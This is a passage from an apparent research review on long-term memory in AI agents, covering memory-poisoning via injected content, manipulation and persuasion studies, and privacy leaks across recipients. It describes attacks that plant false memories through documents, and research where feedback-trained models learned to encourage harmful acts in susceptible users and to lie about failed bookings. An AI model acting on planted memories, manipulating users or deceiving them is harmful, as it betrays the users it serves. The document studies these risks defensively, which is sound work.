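Suppose Maya asks the household assistant to summarise a recruitment newsletter, and text in it leads the assistant to store "Tom has told his family he is leaving his job." The assistant might then reveal her secret, because the false record removes the reason to keep it. The record also seems to confirm what she suspects. The newsletter's author doesn't need to know that Maya exists. None of these experiments planted a false record of what one person knows about another, so they don't show how often this would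 happen.

### What the defences stop

The easiest defence is to instruct the model not to save memories from outside material. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple version of this instruction stopped every attempt to plant a conversational memory in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only lowered the success rate against GPT-5.5 from 99.8% to 94.6%. A version refined by software cut the rate to 6.2% or less in all six models. When the attacker adapted to that version, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. Neither version stopped the models from saving what users asked them to remember.

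Detectors for ordinary prompt injection catch only some planted memories. Of the four that Dash and colleagues tried, the best flagged 68% of attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks with visible signs, such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Retraining or adapting the detectors for planted memories helped little. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 6% of the best detector's alarms would be real. That may be tolerable if an alarm only stops the agent from saving a memory, but not if it blocks the document.

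Another approach is to restrict what the agent may save and from whom. Dash and colleagues recommend narrowing the rules for saving, recording the source of every entry, and keeping outside material separate from the user's own words. An assistant that took preferences only from Priya's messages would not have saved the music shop's line. But it also wouldn't learn from a document she had written about herself unless she told it to.

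Recording a statement's source doesn't help if the agent misunderstands whom the statement is about. *Is it my preference?* reports that existing defences based on provenance miss its attack, because the record correctly identifies who published the post. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a more elaborate defence, which weighs explanations for an apparent change of preference, such as a new job, sarcasm or an attack. An attacker who adapted to this defence doubled their success rate, which left it marginally less secure than a filter based on provenance.

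Software can also limit the damage after a false record is stored. Cahyono had models first list what the user must be told, without looking at the user's profile, and then write the short answer around that list. This method cut the share of answers with missing information from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek when the notes described an anxious user who liked short answers and the request was to keep it simple. Cahyono did not report this test for the planted line.

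Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This works best for planted records that look out of place. Priya might wonder why her assistant favours a shop she has never visited, but she could easily mistake a planted note that she prefers short answers for something she once said.

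## Influencing people with what is remembered about them

An agent can also use its memory to influence the person it remembers, even if no outsider has tampered with the records and all of them are true. An assistant that knows what someone fears and whom they trust can use that knowledge to help them, or to get them to do something that benefits somebody else.

### Where tailoring becomes manipulation

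Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by giving them reasons. Tailoring fits a message to its recipient, and it is helpful when it makes the recipient's own aims easier to pursue. Manipulation is harder to define. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an influential account in 1996, which starts from the idea that there are ideals for mental states. Beliefs should fit the evidence, fear should fit the danger, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator regards as ideal.

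Suppose Leila, whose father may be diabetic, once told her health assistant that she is afraid of getting diabetes. The assistant could later write, "Your blood test is on Thursday. You were worried about diabetes, so you may want to ask about your glucose." Her fear is relevant to the test, and the reminder helps her address it. The assistant could also write, "Your premium plan ends on Thursday. You said diabetes frightens you." If the plan does nothing about diabetes, her fear is irrelevant to the renewal, and the message influences her by making it seem relevant. Both messages are true, so checking their accuracy wouldn't show which one is manipulative.

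The case is harder if Leila keeps more appointments when frightened and the assistant therefore exaggerates her risk. This is still manipulation on Noggle's account, though it may be good for her health. Whether it is wrong, all things considered, is a separate question.

The account also depends on what the manipulator thinks, and a language model may have no view on how frightened Leila ought to be. The definition can be applied to software if intention is left out and the only test is whether the influence works by making her more or less afraid than the facts warrant. But an assistant that alarms her because of an outdated record would then count as manipulating her, though many people would call that a mistake.

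### An argument with three premises

The worry that memory will make agents more influential rests on three claims:

1. A longer memory gives an agent a more accurate user model.
2. A more accurate user model makes the agent's influence more effective.
3. A developer, an operator (the business that deploys the agent) or a training signal rewards that influence.

If all three hold, agents will influence people more as they remember more about them. If each holds only slightly, the combined effect will be small. The argument applies to honest persuasion as well as manipulation. It becomes an argument about manipulation specifically if the reward is the same whether or not the influence leaves people with a truer picture of their situation.

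### What an agent learns in eighty sessions

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured how much an assistant's records reveal about a person over 80 sessions. They built 300 simulated users from US census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, occupation and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models took turns as the assistant. The software summarized the sessions in every run, but the assistant could read summaries of earlier sessions in only some runs. After every fifth session, the assistant's model read all the summaries so far and guessed the 24 attributes.

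By the later sessions, all four models guessed more attributes correctly from runs where the assistant had used its memory, and the gap generally widened over time. Early on, memory could be a disadvantage because conversations were shorter and users wrote less. For one model, the disadvantage lasted until about the halfway point.

This supports the claim that memory improves a user model, at least for stable facts. The simulated users' attributes were census categories rather than fears or loyalties, and they never changed, so a correct record could not go out of date. In HorizonBench, where preferences did change, models often missed the change even when given the relevant conversations.

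People may also feel that an agent knows them even when its model of them is inaccurate. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day study of a companion agent. Participants wrote less over time but rated the agent's immediate helpfulness slightly higher in the second week (5.14 on average) than in the first (4.94). The agent's memory of earlier sessions contributed to their sense that it was personal to them. Neither result measures whether the agent's model of them was accurate.

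### How an agent's guesses return as facts

Kaneko and colleagues traced the extra information to a loop. The assistant mentions something it has recorded or guessed, the user confirms it or doesn't correct it, and the next summary records the exchange. In their example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a new detail, which goes into memory as well.

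The mention can be a statement, a question that asks for confirmation, or a presupposition, such as advice that makes sense only for someone who works shifts. The timing of users' disclosures suggests that these mentions matter. In the opening messages of a session, before the assistant had replied, users stated an attribute outright about as often with memory (21.2% of messages) as without (20.5%). In later messages, the rates were 18.5% and 12.1%. More than a third of the replies written with memory carried forward something from an earlier session.

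Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the loop reinforces itself by continuing the memory runs from session 40 for ten sessions, while another model removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies. Users then stated 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions were not removed. The researchers had also replayed single turns to measure how much one mention changes the user's next message. The drop was 2.3 times what those replays predicted, so a mention also makes later mentions, and the disclosures that follow them, more likely.

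When instructed not to state their attributes, users rarely corrected the model's wrong guesses, because a correction would have revealed the attribute. Declining to discuss a subject could also be revealing. Users without health insurance declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than insured users. After a refusal, the model leaned towards guessing that the user was uninsured, which exposed some users and mislabelled others.

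Nobody in the simulation was trying to extract anything, and the assistant's instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged inferring attributes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore treats the loop as unintended disclosure that runs from the point where an agent uses a memory back to the point where it writes one.

Suppose Maya asks the household assistant for a cheaper summer holiday, and it suggests a campsite that "would still be affordable on one salary". Maya books the campsite and says nothing about the salary. The summary may then record that she is planning for a single income, although she asked only about the price and the assistant supplied the reason. Kaneko and colleagues measured what users disclosed, not what they came to believe, so their results don't show whether such remarks would also make her more certain about Tom.

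The evidence from real people is limited but consistent. In a pilot with eight participants, the agent alternated between periods with and without memory. For all eight, the model inferred more attributes for the first time in the periods with memory, although the researchers had asked the participants not to state any. If memory made no difference and each participant were equally likely to have more of these inferences in either condition, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that all eight would have more with memory. Eight participants are too few to show how large the effect is.

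Kaneko and colleagues gave two models a short instruction not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. This removed most of the problem. Correct guesses fell to about the level without memory, helpfulness did not change, and the assistant kept most of its improved consistency across sessions. Anonymising what users wrote, or what the software stored, reduced that consistency much more. However, an operator who profits from a fuller profile has little reason to add the instruction.

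### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

Early experiments produced conflicting results on whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched messages (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*). Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from personalizing GPT-4's political messages, however many personal attributes the model used (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against reading this result as proof that personalization cannot work, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

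The result people most often cite in favour of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people each had a short online debate with another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received data such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with this data and humans without it were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This comparison changes both the type of opponent and the opponent's access to personal data.

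Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that claim and revised P to 0.07. The data raised the odds of higher agreement by 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%). Converted in the same way as the 64.4%, this means GPT-4 would be more persuasive with the data than without it in about 60% of unequal pairs (interval 49% to 69%). The study is therefore consistent with both a large benefit from personal data and no benefit.

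An earlier review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), took the same research to suggest that personalization was crucial, because GPT-4 clearly beat the human baseline with the data but not without it. That inference is unsafe because one result can be statistically significant and another narrowly miss significance even if the two barely differ.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate from a far larger study, in which 19 models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults in conversation. Some methods gave the model a person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Others also used nine demographic and political details about each participant in training. Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95%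 interval 0.22 to 0.64), and it added no more than 1 point with any single method.

Other factors mattered more than personal data. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to offer facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, the tuning that follows a model's general training, were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinions. The effect of personal data was about a twentieth of what the basic instruction achieved without it.

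### Persuading strangers

AI can be very persuasive without knowing much about the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of them measured agreement with a UK policy before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

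| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. On Noggle's account, this is a warning sign, because a method that works equally well with false claims can easily move beliefs away from the evidence.

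In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and talking to a canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

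None of these studies tested an agent with a long-term memory of the person. The AI had at most a few facts about each person and one short exchange with them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how persuasive an agent would be after following someone's worries and decisions for two years. That history might help it persuade much more than knowing the person's age and political party would, or hardly at all if persuasion depends mainly on how many claims the AI makes.

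*MERIT* (2026) describes a design for an agent that tries to persuade the same person repeatedly over several years. Its memory holds past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that have worked on them, and how they make concessions. These records describe what persuades the person, which the model would have to guess from demographic details alone.

A long relationship could also increase influence simply through repetition. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by e points, and a fraction r of the total shift survives until the next conversation. The shift just after each conversation then levels off at

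limit = e / (1 − r)

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the shift remained a month later, the shift would level off at about 17 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which it may not, since people tire of hearing the same case. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

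### What rewards the influence

In all the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, so an operator could get the same behaviour with a few lines of instructions. Attempts to plant commercial preferences in assistants' memories show that some businesses have a motive to do so. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* also describes work in which researchers prompted models to draw personal information out of users and then place sponsored content in their messages.

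Training can produce harmful influence even if nobody asks for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by, for example, drug use or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they could rate harmful encouragement positively. The model learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

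Simple arithmetic shows why knowing the user matters. Suppose a thumbs-up scores +1 and a thumbs-down scores −1, and that the 2% approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98% only of good advice.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00 |

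If a model can tell its users apart, it does slightly better by harming a few of them than by giving everyone good advice, which is its best strategy otherwise. In the experiment, the model told users apart by a description of their character in the prompt, the kind of information a memory store supplies. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so training on their ratings leaves less room for this kind of targeting.

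Ordinary safety tests missed the behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapist model scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but it could also make the behaviour subtler. For example, a model trained as a booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings when there was no filter, but could learn to talk users out of booking when there was one.

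These results show that a reward can produce targeting, but they don't show that any company's training has done so. The researchers simulated the users and designed the users' ratings to be exploitable. The models were small and are now old. When Williams and colleagues tried rewarding effects over up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Influence that builds over months would need training that works over far longer periods.

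A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It also said memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The update made ChatGPT flatter users in general, and OpenAI did not report that it singled out the most susceptible.

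### Memory as an alleged product defect

One lawsuit explicitly links memory to a commercial motive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his loved ones when he talked about his mental health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with features intended to foster psychological dependency, including a persistent memory that stockpiled personal details and a human-like, reassuring manner, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

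The Center for Humane Technology advised the family's legal team. Its *Litigation Case Study* lists memory among the features that the Center stressed in its messaging about the case. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, says in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that companies are racing to design products that "monetize user attention and intimacy".

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, it called the death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company also said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

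These are the two sides' positions in a lawsuit, not a court's findings. In its complaint, the family blames memory together with the chatbot's manner and other features, so even a judgment in its favor might not establish what memory contributed.

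## When a remembered fact reaches the wrong audience

An agent with a memory often writes to people other than its user. It may email a landlord, fill in a loan application or answer a relative on a shared account, with much of what it has stored about the user in its prompt. Some of those facts will be sensitive, as were some of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined, but sensitivity alone doesn't determine who should receive a fact. For example, a blood-sugar reading belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

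In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Five parameters usually describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the rule under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it"). Changing any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

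### Maya's remark, one parameter at a time

Maya has a suspicion about Tom's job. He doesn't know this, so she asked the household assistant not to mention it. In each row of the table, one parameter of that message changes and the other four stay the same.

| Parameter | In Maya's message | After the change | What becomes appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya | Tom tells the assistant himself | The assistant can discuss the plan with Tom, but would need a reason to tell Maya |
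| Recipient | The household assistant | Tom's manager | Nothing, since Tom could lose a promotion over his sister's guess |
| Subject | Tom | Maya, who may leave her own job | Maya can release the information whenever she likes |
| Type of information | A suspicion about his job | A suspicion that he would like a bicycle for his birthday | The assistant can tell the rest of the family, though still not Tom |
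| Transmission principle | "Don't mention it" | "Ask him about it tonight" | The assistant can raise the subject with Tom |

Maya's reason for silence concerns Tom, and even in her original message she didn't say whether the assistant may tell their mother. Most people would assume it may not, because they know how confidences work in families. The assistant has to apply the same norm without being told.

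Hannoon and colleagues describe contextual integrity as replacing the division between public and private with questions about role, purpose and norms. Whether a disclosure violates privacy therefore depends on more than whether the fact was secret. Half of Tom's office may know that he is looking for work, but the assistant would still do wrong by mentioning it to his manager. A patient who tells a doctor something that nobody else knows gives up a secret without losing privacy.

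It also differs from consent, which is only one possible transmission principle. Maya may have agreed to the memory feature when she set up the assistant, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant may use her remark when it talks to Tom. Tom hasn't agreed to anything, but people have always confided worries about their brothers. If an assistant needed consent from everyone a user mentioned, it couldn't help with family problems.

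The theory depends on norms, but people don't yet share many norms about household assistants. Anyone testing an agent against the theory must therefore decide which information flows are wrong, and some of those decisions will be disputable.

### One user, many recipients

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write on a user's behalf without telling recipients too much. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord. The model received all of that person's facts at once and wrote a message to the recipient.

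The researchers had GPT-5 judge which facts belonged in each message while playing three roles: a person who guards their privacy closely, a pragmatist, and a person who hardly cares about privacy. They sampled its judgment ten times in each role and kept a label only when every sample agreed. An average task had about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. Another 56, or 38%, had no label because GPT-5's answers conflicted or it abstained, so the test covers only the clearer cases.

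The table gives the share of facts that a model leaked at least once, and the average share of needed facts that it included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
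| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leak rate is a worst case over roughly 230 messages per person, not the chance that a given message contains a leak. Each model attempted every task five times, and one leak in any attempt was enough to count. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, recorded a leak only if the message stated the fact in full. GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out more than half of the information its messages needed.

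Leaks accumulate as people use the model more. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it attempted each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. If chance alone decided which facts came out, and every fact were equally exposed, five attempts would have leaked

1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 0.40

or 40% of the facts. If the same facts came out every time, the figure would have stayed at 9.6%. The actual result lies between the two, so GPT-5 seems to leak some facts repeatedly and others only now and then. A user who checks one draft and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about the next draft of the same message.

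Many leaks were close to the subject of the message. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but it also leaked 14% of those the office didn't need. Other leaks are harder to explain. Messages from GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B gave a landlord the date a nursing board had suspended the user's licence, gave a human resources department the file number of a divorce case, and told an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

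Remembered preferences cause a similar problem. A user who enjoys jokes in chat probably doesn't want one in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* reports that frontier models have trouble keeping a user's preferences out of messages to third parties, and that models that follow preferences more closely also over-apply them more.

A longer memory makes leaks more likely. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 more facts that didn't belong in the message and kept the needed facts constant, it leaked more and included no more of what the recipient needed. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, used invented people, and put every fact in the prompt. A memory system that retrieves only a few records would have kept some of these facts from the model.

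### Several users, one system

In a workplace, an agent may also reveal one colleague's information to another. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 invented tasks such as assigning work or deciding whether a hospital should discharge a patient. Every fact had labels for whether the task called for it and which colleagues could know it. For example, it may be proper for human resources to know about an employee's medical appointment, while a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11.

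The researchers compared a single agent that had all the facts with two arrangements in which each user had an agent that had only that user's facts. These agents exchanged messages through a coordinator in one arrangement and directly in the other. All the agents had a strong instruction to protect privacy and no memory beyond the task. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used | Facts exposed to the wrong colleague | Needed facts gathered | Tasks decided correctly |
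|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| One agent each, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| One agent each, talking directly | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The 100% means that everyone talks to an agent that holds everyone's facts, not that the agent told everyone everything. Splitting up the information reduced violations, but much of the reduction came from the agents sharing less of everything, including what the task required. Every task had a solution that broke no rule, so the models could in principle have shared what was required without any violations.

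Gupta and colleagues then gave each of the directly connected agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a private memory and access to a shared one that all of them could read and write. The agents gathered more of the facts they needed, by 14 to 25 percentage points depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Under the strongest instruction, they also passed on fewer inappropriate facts in their messages (6.4%, down from 9.9%). But the share of facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it.

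The agents had begun to read the shared store instead of asking one another, so the exposure moved from their messages into memory. A test of the messages alone would have shown an improvement. As in the table, a fact counts as exposed if the wrong user's agent could read it, whether or not that agent told the user. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the leak rates of Mireshghallah and colleagues, who counted what recipients were told.

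Models most often failed to withhold private facts that seemed relevant. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of the personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed to bear on the decision but didn't. GPT-5's letters to the financial aid office show the same weakness. Models usually leave a hobby out of a staffing decision, but they often disclose that someone is "at the clinic from 10 to 11" when "busy from 10 to 11" would be enough.

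Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels in 86.5% of cases on whether a task called for a fact, and in 80.6% on who could see the fact. Small differences between models' scores may therefore come from disputable labels.

### Secrets that no single record contains

An agent can also reveal something that its user never told it. Suppose a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the booking code. Later the agent reads a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these records show that the user will be at that clinic for counselling on that date, though none of them reveals this alone. The agent might then disclose the visit in something as ordinary as a packing list.

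The example comes from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases of this form. In each case, the sessions together establish the secret, though no single session does, and the later task doesn't require it. Six memory systems processed the sessions, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, did the task using what they retrieved. The researchers instructed the model not to volunteer private facts, and counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the entire secret: the service, place, date and person.

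The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when the prompt contained the full conversations, and never when it had no history. Memory systems can appear more private than a transcript partly because they lose information. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but the service, place and date all reached the model in only 60% of its trials. With A-Mem, all three reached the model every time, and the disclosure rate was the highest of the six memory systems. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, it had kept the secret when it read the full conversations, so reorganising the records sometimes made the connection easier to state.

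Disclosure depends on the links between records as well as on what each record contains. In 207 cases, replacing the names and codes that tied the records together, while leaving the service, place and date visible, lowered the disclosure rate from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A check that examines one record at a time for sensitive words would have given the same results before and after the replacement.

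Yang and colleagues also tried five ways of preventing disclosure. The table shows the results for A-Mem.

| Measure | Secret disclosed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Instruction to share as little as possible | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Replacing shared names and codes | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% |

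The filter appears to work best, but it was given information about what each task permitted, and a real system would need a source for that information. Most of the rise in completed tasks came from tasks that count as complete only if the answer omits unrelated personal details. There was no similar gain on tasks that depend on content.

Yang and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and these completed few of the tasks even without any safeguard. Language models judged the answers, and people did not systematically check those judgments. A stronger model might be more discreet, or better at putting the clues together.

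### Memories that leave a trace without being stated

All of these tests look for a fact in the text that an agent produces. A memory can also influence an answer that never mentions it, and that influence may be detectable. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied routine messages written by Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a classifier to guess, from the messages, which of 15 memories about an invented user had been in the model's prompt. They measured its success as

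advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect guesser scores 1. The classifier scored 0.319. A language model that looked only for facts stated in the text scored 0.058.

The classifier flagged about 64% of the memories that were present, but also about 32% of those that were absent, so a single guess would be poor evidence about a person. With its false-alarm rate lowered to match the text-reading judge's 2.4%, it found 14.0% of the memories that were present, compared with the judge's 8.2%. The experiment used one profile and one model, and the classifier chose from a set of memories known in advance. The result is more worrying for privacy tests than for any particular user, because a test that checks only the text will miss some of a memory's influence.

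An agent's choices can reveal facts that its wording doesn't. Suppose Ana, a vegetarian, has an agent that arranges her business dinners. A client asks it for restaurant suggestions, without mentioning food preferences, and every restaurant it suggests is vegetarian. The client can guess why without seeing the agent's memory or being told about Ana's diet.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested how much an outsider could infer from choices like these. The outsider could make only ordinary requests and had no access to the user's account or records. Across four benchmarks, their attack scored more than six times as high as the strongest earlier one at recovering retained information. This ratio compares attacks, so it doesn't show what share of an agent's memory of a person an outsider would learn. The attack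 also recovered information from three commercial memory services and from OpenClaw.

The finding weakens a common argument for compact user models. Replacing a person's words with a short summary makes those words harder to extract. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, summarising reduced exact recovery of planted strings by 64% to 76%. But if a summary is good enough to guide the agent's choices, those choices can reveal information from it. Defences applied to individual responses left much of the information recoverable, and a stronger defence that tracked the exchange over time made the agent less useful to its owner.

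Such inferences aren't always a violation. Someone who arranges dinner with Ana would expect to learn what she eats, and the restaurant has to know. It becomes a problem when a choice reveals more than the occasion calls for. If the agent also avoided every place that serves alcohol, the client might conclude that Ana was pregnant or had once had a drinking problem.

### People who never used the agent

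Leila once told her health assistant that her brother thinks their father might be diabetic. The father may never have opened the assistant, but it now stores a guess about his health. Unlike Maya, he had no chance to ask for discretion. He also can't use any legal rights he has over the record if he doesn't know it exists.

Researchers have paid little attention to people in his position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. It identified 118 distinct risks in those studies and classified the other people's involvement 123 times. In 100 of these classifications, the other person used the assistant or communicated through it. In 15, the person was nearby, for example within range of a microphone, or encountered what the assistant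 said or did. Only 8 covered people who were simply described in someone else's information.

These numbers measure what researchers have studied, not how often people are affected. An assistant with access to one person's email, calendar and documents can read about most of that person's friends and colleagues, so people are probably described in someone else's data far more often than the count suggests.

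In a related experiment on people in the same virtual room, *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) used 40 scripted conversations, each between two invented people and an agent. Each person had eight attributes. Four came up in the conversation, and the other four appeared only in the person's profile. When one person asked about the other, an agent with both profiles gave better answers but also used attributes that the other person hadn't revealed. One model did so in 45.3% of its answers.

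Instructions to respect privacy reduced this, but the strictest wording also made the agent refuse questions whose answers had already come up in the conversation. The three models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the 45.3% is weak evidence about frontier models. The person under discussion was also present and could object, whereas Leila's father wouldn't be there to hear what the assistant said about him.

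### Separate stores

A separate store for each user works only if the software keeps the stores apart. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which two people used the same application in separate sessions, but both sessions used a cache that didn't distinguish between them. They also found that when a memory had several users, deletion, redaction and access controls didn't always work consistently for everyone.

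A separate store can't stop an agent from telling people what is in it. All the leaks that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured came from models that held only one user's facts. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, agents that started with only their own users' facts still exposed about 16% of restricted facts to the wrong colleague by passing them on in messages. A separate store doesn't protect non-users either, since the remark about Leila's father would be in Leila's own store. Separating the stores also makes agents miss information they need, as they did when Gupta and colleagues split up the facts.

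### Permission checks before retrieval

Ordinary software can also check who is allowed to receive a record before the model sees it. This prevents a withheld record from influencing the answer, whether through a quotation, a choice of restaurant or a statistical trace. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes controlling authorization throughout the life of a memory.

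The check is only as good as the audience recorded for each memory, and consolidation makes that audience hard to keep track of. Suppose the assistant merges record a with record b. The safe rule is to show the merged record only to people who could see both:

audience(merged) = audience(a) ∩ audience(b)

If only Maya may see her suspicion, and only Tom may see his request for help with his spending, then nobody could be shown a record that combines them, and the assistant would have to keep the two separate. If it instead showed the combined record to anyone allowed to see either original, Maya and Tom would each learn what the other had told it.

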